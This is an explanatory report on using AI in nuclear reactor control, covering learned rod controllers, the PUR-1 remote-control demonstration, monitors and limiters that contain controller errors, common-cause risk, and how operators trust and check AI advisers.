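More data clearly helped, but the comparison with the rules is weak. The researchers acknowledge that neither rule represents modern reactor control, and they plan to test against stronger methods. The six-gain rule succeeded every time in four of its six categories. It did badly mainly in large power reductions, where it succeeded only 16.9% of the time because rods already deep in the core have little further effect. An engineer might fix much of this problem by adding one more rule to bring in the other bank.

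None of these controllers used feedback, either. KOMODO accepts one command, calculates the whole manoeuvre and returns the final power, whereas an ordinary controller measures the result and corrects itself every cycle. The study therefore tests how well a model plans a single move, not whether it could hold a reactor steady for an hour. Every run also began with the rods in the same positions and the plant in normal condition. The researchers say they have not tested sensor faults, abnormal conditions, operation over several steps or estimates of uncertainty.

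The model's failures are more useful to an engineer than its average score. With 100,000 training runs, it got every medium and large power change right, but only 86% of the small ones. According to the researchers' breakdown by type of movement, the trouble came from moving both banks at once, which the model did 75 times and got right only 23 times. That accounts for nearly all of its 53 failures. (The paper also gives a worst error of under 2%, which can't be right if 53 runs missed by more than 5%.)

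A conventional rule that blocks simultaneous movements and leaves those cases to another controller would have prevented most of the failures. Such a rule is easy to write after seeing the results, so it would need testing on new runs. Still, it shows how a simple limit can make up for a known weakness in a complicated component.

### What AI has moved at Purdue

PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, was the first US reactor to get a licence for fully digital instrumentation and control. In 2025 Purdue presented it as a test bed for AI tools that monitor a reactor and predict problems. AI has since moved a rod there, though not one of the reactor's own control rods.

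*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction, so no command can return that way. Commands from the digital twin, a set of computer models that follows the reactor in real time, go to a separate test rig in the reactor pool. The rig changes the reactor's power slightly by moving an auxiliary rod containing indium foils. The reactor's three control rods remain on their own isolated control system.

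In their main experiment, the digital twin informed operators, who twice took the reactor from zero to 10% power, then to 65% and back to zero. The twin's estimates of power differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average. Theos and colleagues attribute this mostly to the curves that relate each rod's position to its effect, and to errors that pass from one model to the next. A controller that corrects itself every second can work with a model this inaccurate, but one that plans a long manoeuvre in advance probably can't.

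Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a demonstration in which AI physically adjusted the power of a real reactor, PUR-1 in Indiana. Researchers in Idaho first adjusted its power with an ordinary automatic control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model. Commands sent from Idaho moved "an auxiliary control rod", and nobody in Indiana moved a rod by hand. The announcement doesn't identify the rod, but it was probably the indium one, because Theos and colleagues describe no route for outside commands to any other rod. The indium rod can make only small changes in power.

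Idaho National Laboratory says the system smoothed out small power fluctuations and the reactor's own safety controls could always override it. The laboratory doesn't give the size of the fluctuations or the length of the test, or compare the learned model with the ordinary control loop. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the same demonstration but adds no measurements. The test therefore shows that the connection works and that a learned model can use it, but not that learning improved the control. Neither account mentions a test with a failed sensor or a lost connection.

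Theos and colleagues also ran into practical problems that a simulator might not include. Sending the encrypted measurements took 390 milliseconds of each one-second cycle. The ultrasonic sensor that measures the auxiliary rod's position picked up reflections from nearby objects and sometimes gave false readings, so the team moved the sensor and smoothed its signal. The team warns that models become unreliable when the reactor operates outside the range they were trained on.

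Other designs leave less of the decision to a learned model. Chatzidakis (2026), PUR-1's associate director, presented one in March 2026. Fixed rules first limit the possible actions, and a learned model then forecasts the effect of each remaining action. Another program scores the forecasts, rejects any that break a safety constraint and picks the action with the best remaining forecast. *An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a related approach, model-predictive control, with AI forecasts that run faster than real time. Engineers can read the rules and constraints in such designs, but a dangerous action will still pass the safety check if the learned model wrongly predicts a safe result.

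### Safe use of an unsafe component

Bye points to a proposal that would avoid having to trust the learned model, Winther and Fredriksen's *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (2025). Winther and Fredriksen observe that people usually want AI in a control system because it may perform better, and seldom because the plant needs it for safety. If a conventional safety system handles the danger, the AI doesn't have to be safe. When the AI goes wrong, the safety system shuts the plant down and the owner loses production. They call this a problem of reliability, not safety, and managing it takes much less evidence.

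To keep such shutdowns rare, they would leave the old controller in place and add a monitor. In each cycle, the monitor selects either the AI or the old controller to run the plant in the next cycle. Since the safety argument doesn't depend on how the AI works, they say, the AI could keep learning in service.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) criticise the shift in attention from using AI safely to making AI itself safe. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest that people may be able to trust the wider system without trusting its AI component if conventional equipment limits that component's inputs and outputs.

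The argument is harder to make where no separate safety system exists and the old controller has kept the process safe by itself. Winther and Fredriksen say that the owner then has to support three claims:

- The monitor detects that the system has left its defined bounds, and hands over control before the state becomes unsafe.
- The old controller can avoid an unsafe state from the moment it takes over.
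- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

They consider this workable if the process changes slowly enough. They discuss principles, report no experiment, and say that a real system would raise practical and formal issues they do not address.

### One control cycle

Consider an illustrative plant in which a learned controller follows a power target, with a one-second cycle and a target of 90%. A conventional limiter caps the speed of the rods. The monitor hands over to the old controller if the power is more than 3 points from the target, and the protection system trips the reactor at 109%. One cycle might go like this:

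1. The detectors measure a power of 90.5%, and isolation amplifiers pass copies of the signals to the control side.
2. The monitor compares the power with the target. The difference is only half a point, so the AI stays in charge.
3. The AI makes a mistake and commands the rods to withdraw at 40 steps a minute, although the power is already too high. The old controller calculates that the rods should go in slowly, but its output is disconnected.
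4. The limiter cuts the speed to 8 steps a minute.
5. The rods withdraw a little and the power begins to rise.
6. The protection system compares its own measurements with 109% and takes no action.

If the AI repeats this mistake every second and the power rises by 0.1 percentage points a second, the power reaches 93% after 25 seconds. The monitor then hands control to the old controller, which inserts the rods. If the monitor fails, the power reaches 109% after about three minutes and the protection system trips the reactor. Without the limiter, if the power rose five times as fast, it would reach 93% in 5 seconds and 109% in 37 seconds.

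A speed limit therefore gains time but doesn't stop a persistent error, while a limit on total movement can stop one. For example, the plant could let the AI shift the rods by only a few steps from the position the old controller would choose. PUR-1's weak auxiliary rod has a similar effect, because it can add very little power however badly the AI moves it. But a controller with so little influence can also do less good.

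The monitor in this example watches the plant rather than the AI's commands, as Winther and Fredriksen prefer. A monitor that checked commands would reject any it didn't recognize as acceptable, including some that were better than the old controller's. But a monitor that watches the plant intervenes later, after the AI has pushed the plant into an unusual state. The old controller then has to recover from conditions that it would never have caused and may not have been tested for.

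The handover can also go wrong because the old power controller, like the pressurizer's, probably responds partly to accumulated error. If the AI has held the power half a point too high for ten minutes, the idle controller has accumulated 300 point-seconds of error, because its commands had no effect. When it takes over, it may insert the rods much too far. The standard remedy is to make the idle controller follow the actual rod position, but the plant then has to show that the remedy works as part of establishing the third claim, that nothing the AI does can make the old controller fail.

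Limits of this kind work only on commands to equipment. They can't stop an AI adviser from giving operators wrong advice.

### How much risk is left?

Suppose the AI still causes one excursion a year that only the protection system can stop, and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are unrelated, the plant can expect 10⁻⁴ unprotected excursions a year, or one in 10,000 years. (Even then the crew may be able to trip the reactor by hand, as at Salem.)

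Now suppose that one excursion in 1,000 comes from a faulty measurement that also blinds the protection system. The AI raises the power because the instruments read too low, and the reactor doesn't trip for the same reason. If f is the number of excursions a year, p is the failure probability of the protection system and s is the share of excursions with such a common cause, the expected number of unprotected excursions a year is:

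f × [(1 − s) × p + s]

With f = 1, p = 10⁻⁴ and s = 10⁻³, this is about 1.1 × 10⁻³, or one in roughly 900 years. The shared cause accounts for only one excursion in 1,000 but about 90% of the remaining risk. The table shows the effect of various improvements.

| Improvement | Unprotected excursions a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Protection system ten times more reliable | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
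| Old controller stops nine in ten of the other excursions | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| AI causes half as many excursions of every kind | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Shared causes ten times rarer | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The old controller hardly helps, because it reads the same false measurement as the AI. The monitor would miss the problem too. More layers help only if they get their information from a different source.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. In a plant with four separate pressure channels, one bad transmitter can't stop the protection system from detecting a pressure excursion. That would take a drift shared by the whole group, as at Millstone. An ordinary controller reading those transmitters would also go wrong, so existing plants already carry some of this risk. AI changes the risk by causing more or fewer excursions than the controller it replaces. If the old controller caused one excursion in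 ten years, an AI that causes one a year raises the risk tenfold, while a smoother AI that causes one in twenty years halves it.

Winther and Fredriksen conclude that a plant with an independent safety system would be as safe as before. The calculation supports this only if the AI doesn't cause many more excursions and doesn't introduce new causes shared by excursions and safety system failures. They recognize this in part by requiring proof that the AI and monitor can't affect the safety system. New shared causes could be hard to spot. For example, a plant might use one learned model both to estimate the pressure for its controller and to decide which protection transmitters need calibration. An error in that model could cause an excursion and leave the transmitters uncalibrated, even if the plant had isolated all the wiring.

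### Extra demands from an office tool

AI can increase the demands on a plant's protection system even if it doesn't control anything. In the turbine example from CNSC, ONR and NRC, an AI system's advice to drop maintenance tasks leads to more reactor trips. One extra trip every two years would add an expected 5 × 10⁻⁵ unprotected events a year if the protection system is unchanged. That is half as many as from a learned controller that causes one excursion a year and shares no causes of failure with the protection system.

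None of the equipment in the control cycle can contain this error, because the AI sends no command for a limiter to cut and the harm comes months later through an ordinary work schedule. The plant would need other safeguards, such as a list of tasks that the AI may not drop, or a rule that restores the old schedule if trips increase. The rule would be slow to take effect. If trips rose by 50%, a plant that normally has one a year would expect three in two years instead of two, and the extra trip could easily be due to chance.

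### The same model in several places

Using copies of one model in several protection channels removes most of the benefit of having several. The two-out-of-four vote cuts a miss rate of 1 in 100 per channel to about 4 in a million, but only if the channels fail independently. Four copies of the same network, reading almost the same pressures, will usually make the same mistake at the same moment, so the vote will fail nearly once in 100 times, about 2,500 times as often as with independent channels. Separately trained networks would do better, but if only 5% of their failures were common to all four, the vote would still fail more than 100 times as often as with independent channels.

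CNSC, ONR and NRC also warn of common-cause failures when several reactor sites use the same AI system. If the AI is only a controller, each plant's protection system should still work, so the most likely result is that many reactors trip at once. Suppose twenty reactors of 1,000 megawatts each use the same controller, and an unusual grid disturbance takes them all outside the conditions it was trained on. The grid could lose 20,000 megawatts during the disturbance. Reactors also normally rely on the grid to power their cooling pumps after a shutdown, so the trips could weaken one of the plants' other defences. Twenty different controllers might cause as many trips over the years, but probably not all on the same day.

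Sharing a model involves a trade-off, because evidence about it also accumulates twenty times as fast. Owners could keep some of both advantages by introducing each new version at one plant first. That would catch faults that appear in normal operation, but not those that appear only during a rare disturbance. Bye asks whether AI will introduce common-cause failures that nobody is thinking of now, which this sort of calculation cannot include.

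### AI in the protection system

The case for containment requires a dependable backup for the AI, and the protection system is the backup for every other system. If AI took over the protection function, Winther and Fredriksen's argument would no longer apply, and the plant would need evidence that the AI itself was reliable. Testing alone can't show that an AI meets the required failure rates. CNSC, ONR and NRC say that AI would be very hard to justify where the consequences of failure are high enough, though they accept that better verification methods may eventually change this.

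Output limits can't contain the errors of an AI protection system either. A limiter can reduce an excessive rod speed to a safe one, but a protection system can only trip the reactor or not, and the dangerous error is failing to trip it in an emergency. Only another system that recognizes the same emergency can catch that error. The AI is therefore unnecessary in any emergency that a conventional system can recognize, and has no backup in the others.

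Machine learning also has less to offer in reactor control than in some other industries. Winther and Fredriksen mention self-driving cars, for which AI may be the only realistic option because nobody can write rules for recognizing everything on a road. A reactor's main limits apply to quantities that a few instruments measure, and a simple circuit can compare each reading with a setpoint.

The strongest argument for AI in protection is that it could add trips without being able to block any. The conventional channels would work as before, and the AI would have a separate, isolated way to open the breakers. It might detect a dangerous combination of readings, such as the falling pressure and rising water level at Three Mile Island, even when none of them has reached its own limit. It might also detect when all the channels measuring the same quantity drift together. If the AI failed to act,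 the plant would be no worse off than it is today.

This arrangement would also need far less evidence. If the conventional system misses one emergency in 10,000, an AI that caught nine in ten of those would reduce the rate to one in 100,000. To support the claim that the AI catches at least nine in ten with 95% confidence, 29 independent tests without a miss would be enough. But the tests would have to represent emergencies that the conventional system misses, and engineers know least about those. The AI would also need its own path to the breakers, because a trip signal sent through a failed driver card would not reach them.

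False trips are the main drawback, because each one interrupts production and makes the plant depend on its cooling systems. Owners could measure the false-trip rate safely by connecting the AI to live plant data but not to the breakers, and counting how often it would have tripped a healthy reactor. Thirty reactor-years without a false trip would support a claim, with 95% confidence, of fewer than one per ten reactor-years. Thirty reactors could collect that much data in a year if they all used the same model.

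Keeping the AI in this purely additional role may be harder. An extra trip brings the owner little income. The owner would gain more by raising the conventional limits, on the grounds that the AI is also monitoring the reactor, so that the reactor could run closer to them. The plant would then depend on the AI between the old limits and the new ones, and the owner would need the evidence that the AI is reliable, which the arrangement was meant to make unnecessary.

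## What happens when operators work with an AI adviser?

When an AI adviser gives a wrong diagnosis, whether the error affects the plant depends on how the operators respond. Although a limiter can cut an excessive rod command, no conventional equipment can stop a crew from believing a diagnosis that is wrong.

Crews save time when they accept correct advice from an AI adviser, and lose that benefit when they reject it. When they reject wrong advice, they lose only the time spent checking it, but accepting it may lead to a harmful action.

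The table compares two imaginary advisers that each give 1,000 pieces of advice. The first is right 90% of the time. The crew has often seen it fail, so they reject 70% of its wrong advice and 10% of its right advice. The second is right 99% of the time. The crew has almost stopped checking it, so they reject 20% of its wrong advice and 1% of its right advice.

| Outcome | Adviser right 90% of the time | Adviser right 99% of the time |
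|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 810 | 980 |
| Right and rejected | 90 | 10 |
| Wrong and rejected | 70 | 2 |
| Wrong and accepted | 30 | 8 |
| Share of errors the crew catches | 70% | 20% |

The crew still accepts fewer errors with the better adviser, 8 instead of 30. But the crew has become much worse at catching the errors that remain, and those may be the serious ones, because developers tend to fix common and simple errors first. If each of the 8 did four times as much harm as each of the 30, the plant would be slightly worse off with the better adviser.

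This can happen even with a diligent crew. If each check takes three minutes, checking all 1,000 pieces of advice takes 50 hours. That is half an hour of checking per error with the first adviser and five hours per error with the second.

Deferring to the adviser can be the right policy on average. Suppose a crew working alone diagnoses 95% of faults correctly, the adviser gets 99% right, and their errors are unrelated. When only one of them is right, it is the adviser about 84% of the time. But if the crew is right 80% of the time in an unfamiliar accident and the adviser only 60%, then when only one of them is right, it is the crew about 73% of the time. Deferring out of habit would then be the wrong policy, and the crew may have no way to tell that the odds have changed.

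### Trust and trustworthiness

Engineers often call a system "trusted" when they mean that it performs well. Bye would call that trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Trust is the user's attitude toward it. An operator may trust a system that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is always right. Researchers call either mismatch miscalibrated trust.

Too much trust leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the system raised no alert. In an error of commission, they follow wrong guidance despite evidence against it. The operators at Three Mile Island did something similar with a much simpler device when they relied on the relief valve's light.

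Trusting the adviser too little is also a problem, because an operator who ignores a correct early warning of a leak loses the time it was supposed to provide.

### Licensed operators and visible automation

The most relevant nuclear experiments come from the Halden project, where Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson studied transparency, meaning how far a system shows its user what it is doing, why, and how sure it is. The automation they tested followed written rules and did not learn. Three of their experiments, all with licensed operators, appear in a review of 17 transparency studies by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*.

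In the first two experiments, operators ran a simulated plant and dealt with faults. In the more transparent version, the screens showed the automation's current activity beside each piece of equipment, separate displays gave details of controllers and automatic sequences, and the system announced some of its activities aloud. Operators with this information responded faster to minor and major upsets, detected more process deviations, completed more of their goals and reported a lower workload.

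The content of the announcements seems to have mattered. In the first experiment, they covered only what had failed, and the operators' ratings of their own situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next) did not improve. In the second, announcements that also covered why the equipment had failed improved the ratings. However, van de Merwe and colleagues point out that the questionnaire may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

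In the third experiment, automation ran the whole plant during a cold start-up while the operators supervised. Extra displays showed the automation's past and current activities. This time the operators detected fewer process deviations and checked information less often, but their workload, situation awareness and success in reaching their goals did not change.

Jamieson's slides in Johnsen's (2011) collection *Visualisering og grensesnitt* describe what appears to be the same automation. Its task was to bring the plant to 50% power. When a problem arose, it paused and held the plant steady until an operator fixed the problem and pressed "Continue". The operators liked the design, and the displays increased their trust in the automation. However, the operators found its strategy unclear while it was paused and wanted more control.

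Higher trust and less checking look like the beginnings of automation bias, but the automation did some basic monitoring of its own, so operators could reasonably have left part of that work to it. The cause of the drop in detection is also unclear, because the review compares more and less transparent displays, whereas the slides compare crews with and without the plant-wide automation.

The contrast is still useful to display designers, because information beside a valve keeps the operator looking at the valve, while a separate screen about the automation may draw attention away from the plant. An AI adviser that shows its diagnoses and explanations in its own window poses this risk. However, none of the three experiments, as the review describes them, measured whether operators would reject a wrong recommendation. The review gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

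### Does more automation make faults harder to handle?

Many researchers expect more automation to improve routine work but leave people less able to cope when the automation fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack model, because a taller tree falls harder. The evidence for it in nuclear operations is mixed.

| Experiment | Participants and setting | Routine work | Faults and awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
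| Automated procedures, EDF, 2002 | Individuals on a full-scope simulator | More efficient with automation | No effect found |
| Automated procedures, Halden, 2002 | Licensed crews on a full-scope simulator | No effect found | Awareness rose with automation |
| Plant-wide automation, Halden, 2009 | Operators on a full-scope simulator | Not the question | Expected losses did not appear |
| Simplified process, Idaho, 2015 | A simulation that psychology students could run | Better with automation | Both worse with more automation |

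The first three rows come from Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a reanalysis of older studies. In the 2009 study, their team looked for moments when operators had lost track of what the plant was doing. They used performance scores, video, interviews and a button that a process expert pressed when a crew seemed to lose track. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the operators had kept track. Process experts examined the 17 cases, and the researchers then concluded that the expected losses of performance were absent.

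The results of the procedure experiments need careful interpretation. The EDF result for routine work is F(2, 10) = 6.80, where F compares the variation between conditions with the random variation within them. Automation therefore explains 2F / (2F + 10), or about 58%, of the variation. That is a large share, but the sample was small. The slides describe the participants as mostly engineers at one point and as licensed operators at another, and the participants did not have to use the automated procedures.

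In the second procedure experiment, the effect on awareness was of borderline statistical significance (F(3, 63) = 2.68). The slides give an effect size of 0.30, but the formula that reproduces their other two effect sizes for that experiment gives 0.11, so the benefit to awareness was probably modest. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack model with licensed crews and realistic procedures, and describe the support for it in complex work as weak.

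The Idaho experiments found the opposite. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, used a fictional chemical plant with two mixing tanks. Depending on the condition, the software did nothing, suggested actions, took over the tasks participants delegated to it, or ran everything. In the second experiment, more automation kept the process within limits better during normal running but led to poorer awareness and performance after faults. Letting participants choose what to delegate improved normal running but not awareness or performance after faults. The first experiment, with 101 psychology students, found no difference between letting participants delegate tasks and having the software only suggest actions.

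Experience probably explains part of the disagreement. A licensed crew knows the plant, has written procedures and works as a team, while a student with brief training depends much more on the software. But realistic simulators also make effects harder to find, because the large differences between scenarios add a lot of random variation. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that similar Halden experiments did detect the effects their designers expected. Skraaning and Jamieson's own results are a good reason to doubt that the trade-off is automatic, but they don't show that it is absent.

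The amount of automation is also hard to measure. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm experts' ratings of six realistic scenarios from 1998, they counted how often and how long automatic devices worked and how often operators replaced them. Different ways of combining these counts could justify almost any rating. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) divide operators' diagnosis and action into steps with different levels of automation. The Halden result suggests that designers should test such levels with crews before using them to predict performance.

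### Automation that fails while working as designed

An AI adviser can mislead a crew without breaking down. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) distinguishes elementary failures, such as a programming error or a loss of power, from systemic ones. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as intended but receive a false measurement, compete with another automatic system, or operate outside the conditions it was designed for.

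Automation can also hide a fault. Suppose a small leak drains water from the pressurizer, and a controller adds water at the same rate. The level stays normal, and only the extra flow indicates a leak. Every computer is working correctly, but an adviser that relies on the level will report nothing. A crew that takes this as reassurance and misses the leak makes an error of omission.

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) uses the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as its main example. An automatic function acted on unreliable input, and the pilots' interaction with it broke down. The paper cites emails between the developers and the regulator as evidence that the function was deliberately hidden from the pilots.

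Halden has begun experiments on systemic failures with a simulator of a small modular reactor. Operators work alone, and the researchers plan to test ways of helping them. IFE (2024), the Norwegian institute that hosts the project, lists a talk on the second experiment in the programme of a May 2025 meeting. Neither document reports results. Testing operators alone also leaves out the crew, whose members might correct one another. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, questions how useful the idea of automation failure remains as the system is defined more broadly to include people and organisations.

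### When the advice is wrong

No published nuclear study seems to have given licensed crews a machine-learning adviser, deliberately made some of its diagnoses wrong, and counted how many of those the crews accepted. The IAEA reports a positive assessment of an AI fault-detection aid on a full-scope simulator, but its account doesn't show how a crew would handle a wrong diagnosis. The best substitute evidence comes from medicine and aviation.

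Stein summarizes a randomized study in which clinicians across 13 US states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Advice from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. In other medical studies, people changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after receiving automated advice. When researchers deliberately gave trainee doctors inaccurate readings of heart traces, the doctors' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%.

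In cockpit simulators, pilots followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their own earlier assessments. Some who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert shut one down when it happened. A plant therefore can't rely on its operators' own predictions of how they will respond to bad advice.

Stein writes mainly about staff who review safety documents, and these medical and aviation results don't transfer directly to a control room. Clinicians reading written cases usually decide alone and can't watch how the patient responds. A nuclear crew has several people, procedures that call for independent checks, and instruments that soon show whether an action worked. But Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. If everyone in the crew has read the same diagnosis on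 the same screen, their judgments may not be independent.

Feeling personally accountable for the decision seems to help people make fewer errors of both kinds, but requiring them to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. Training also seems to work better when people experience deliberate failures of the automation than when instructors only warn them that it can fail.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

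Suppose an AI adviser diagnoses a stuck-open relief valve. It could show the crew how it works, such as which signals most affected its calculation and what data it was trained on. Or it could show the reasons for the diagnosis: the pressure is falling, the pipe downstream of the valve is hot, and closing a second valve in the same line should stop the fall.

Operators have more use for the reasons, which are also the only kind of explanation that Bye expects from AI. They can read the pipe temperature and close the second valve, but can do very little with the news that signal 14 had a weight of 0.37. (Bye calls these two kinds "seeing-into" and "seeing-through" transparency, while Skraaning and colleagues use "seeing-through" for automation so smooth that the user doesn't notice it.)

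Experiments on explanations often report only whether people made more correct decisions, which can hide a loss of vigilance. If 900 of 1,000 pieces of advice are right and an explanation makes people more willing to accept all of it, they could make more correct decisions overall while also accepting more of the wrong advice.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 765 (85%) | 855 (95%) |
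| Wrong advice rejected | 50 (50%) | 40 (40%) |
| Correct decisions | 815 | 895 |

Overall accuracy rises by eight percentage points, but people catch fewer errors. An experiment has to report the two rows separately to show whether explanations help people catch errors or only make them more likely to accept the AI's advice.

The published results suggest that transparency may both help people detect wrong advice and make them more inclined to agree with the automation. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, in which transparency greatly improved accuracy but also made people depend more on the automation. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, likewise write that transparency usually improves accuracy but can increase a bias towards agreeing. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe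 an experiment in which people choosing plans for military drones and other uncrewed vehicles accepted more right proposals and rejected more wrong ones, so better detection is possible.

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that transparency led people to verify advice less and decide faster, and counts both as advantages. On high-risk missions, however, people checked more and were better at rejecting wrong advice. A control room might want to preserve that extra checking even if it takes longer.

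Showing people how confident an AI adviser is may reduce one kind of error only by increasing another. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants rejected more wrong advice when the displayed confidence was low, but they also rejected more right advice, and overall accuracy did not improve. Such a display could still be useful in a plant where accepting a wrong diagnosis does far more harm than rejecting a right one, provided the displayed confidence is low when the adviser is wrong.

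In the medical study that Stein describes, explanations did little to protect clinicians from persistently bad advice. Compared with using no AI, biased advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. An AI adviser can give convincing reasons for a wrong diagnosis. In a plant, operators also can't use an explanation to check a diagnosis if both rely on the same faulty sensor.

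Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. In 12 of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, the participants were not experts in the task, and only four studies definitely used experts. The pace of the task may also matter. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people made decisions while the situation kept changing, and transparency had no measurable effect.

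In the same experiment, people with the aid did better than people alone but worse than the aid alone. The crew using the first adviser in the opening table would also be right more often if it accepted all the advice, because it rejects 90 correct pieces of advice to catch 70 wrong ones. But if rejecting correct advice delays the crew by ten minutes and accepting wrong advice can damage the core, the crew should be willing to be right less often to catch more of the dangerous errors.

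### What an alarm filter can hide

After a large disturbance, alarms can arrive faster than anyone can read them, as they did at Three Mile Island. Ordinary software can already hide some of them by rule, such as a low steam-flow alarm from a turbine that has just shut down as intended. A filter trained on past events would instead estimate which alarms matter and show those first.

Bye thinks even language models might help here, because operators often recognize the plant's condition from the pattern of alarms. He describes such a filter as an addition to the operators' own analysis. He reports no trial of one, so its benefits and dangers are still hypothetical.

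Suppose a disturbance sets off 100 alarms, of which five matter. The filter hides 90% of the other 95 and has a 98% chance of keeping each important one. The crew then sees about 14 alarms instead of 100. But if the filter's errors are unrelated, the chance that it keeps all five important alarms is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so in about one disturbance in ten it hides an alarm the crew needs.

The hidden alarm may well be an unusual one. If developers train the filter on alarms that operators acted on, it will give a low rank to an alarm that nobody has needed before. The meaning of an alarm can also depend on how long it lasts. When a relief valve opens briefly, the tank that collects its steam may set off a brief alarm, which a filter could learn to hide as a normal consequence. If the valve sticks open, the same alarm stays on, and the filter hides one of the best clues that the valve is stuck.

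Experienced operators also notice when an expected alarm doesn't appear. If three alarms normally follow a pump failure and only two arrive, the missing one may indicate a second fault. If a filter always hides the third alarm, the crew can't tell whether it went off.

Designers can avoid some of these problems by sorting alarms instead of deleting them, keeping the full list visible in order of arrival, and exempting alarms for essential safety functions. But a crew under pressure may never look at the full list. Simulator trials should therefore include scenarios where the filter hides an important alarm, and measure how long the crew takes to find it.

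### Loss of skill and ways to preserve it

Bainbridge (1983) noted the irony that the more advanced a process plant's control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Automation handles the easy cases, so operators get less practice but must still handle the cases it can't. Bye asks whether operators who have only ever monitored and reviewed will be able to intervene.

Operators who work with an AI adviser may lose attention during a quiet shift and lose skill over years. Cummings and Thornburg's briefing, *Automation and HSI Complexity in Advanced Reactors*, proposed an experiment on attention in which people would watch a highly automated nuclear task for four hours before a critical event. The briefing gives the design but no results, and even a good result wouldn't show whether operators keep their skills. Finding that out would require following crews with and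 without the adviser for months or years and testing them all without it.

There is very little evidence that nuclear operators suffer lasting skill loss. Stein cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew's manual response was wrong. He warns against attributing the accident to automation bias alone, and one crash can't show how much skill the pilots had lost. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants performed poorly when the researchers suddenly withdrew the aid. They had learned little of the task while using it, so their poor performance isn't evidence that they lost a skill.

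Unlike both groups, nuclear operators already learn to handle serious accidents mainly on simulators, because such accidents are so rare. An adviser needn't change that. Operators are most at risk of losing practice with everyday faults. If a crew diagnoses 40 minor faults a year and an adviser takes over 90% of them, only four are left. Diagnosing these faults probably also teaches operators how their particular plant behaves, which a simulator may reproduce less well.

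AI could also keep operators active, for example by giving work back to them when their attention drops. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a simulator that switches off part of the automation when measured vigilance falls, so the controller has to resolve conflicts between aircraft by hand. *Biosignal-Based Attention Monitoring to Support Nuclear Operator Safety-Relevant Tasks* applies attention monitoring to tasks on a compact nuclear simulator, including a loss of coolant. A plant using this method would have to avoid giving operators extra work just as an emergency begins.

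Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea, giving operators good and bad advice in random order so that they always have to think. Suppose a plant adds 100 false pieces of advice to 1,000 from the adviser that is right 99% of the time. Ten of the 1,000 are already wrong, so 10% of all the advice is now wrong, as with the less accurate adviser in the opening table. If the crew again catches 70% of errors, only 3 of the 10 genuine errors get through instead of 8. But the crew will also accept 30 of the planted errors, so the software must reveal each one before anyone acts on it. The idea is much safer on a simulator, because a crew in a real emergency shouldn't have to wonder whether a piece of advice is a test.

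A simpler option is to have the crew record its own diagnosis before the adviser displays one. This keeps the crew in practice at diagnosis and gives it an opinion that the machine hasn't influenced. It takes time, so it suits a slowly drifting pump better than a large leak. For fast events, the adviser could display its advice at once, and crews could practise the same events on a simulator with the adviser switched off.

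## How well do language models do control-room work?

An AI adviser needs a language model if operators are to question it in ordinary words. Researchers have built such assistants for simulators and test rigs, and one group has tested a language model on an old licensing examination for American reactor operators. The results are fairly encouraging for looking up information, but they are much weaker evidence that a crew could rely on a model's diagnosis.

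### From a question to an answer

A language model by itself can't read the plant's instruments and may know little about the plant's own procedures. An assistant therefore has to put both into the prompt, the text that the model receives. Suppose the pressurizer's pressure is falling and an operator asks what to do. A typical assistant would work like this:

1. Conventional software reads the instruments and writes out the values with labels, such as "pressurizer pressure, channel I: 2190 psig".
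2. A search program finds passages in the plant's documents that resemble the question.
3. The software combines standing instructions, plant data, passages and question into one prompt.
4. The language model writes an answer that cites the passages.
5. The operator reads the answer and can open the cited pages.

Some assistants can also take actions through function calling. The model writes the name of a function and its settings, such as a rod bank and a position, and a conventional program carries out the command.

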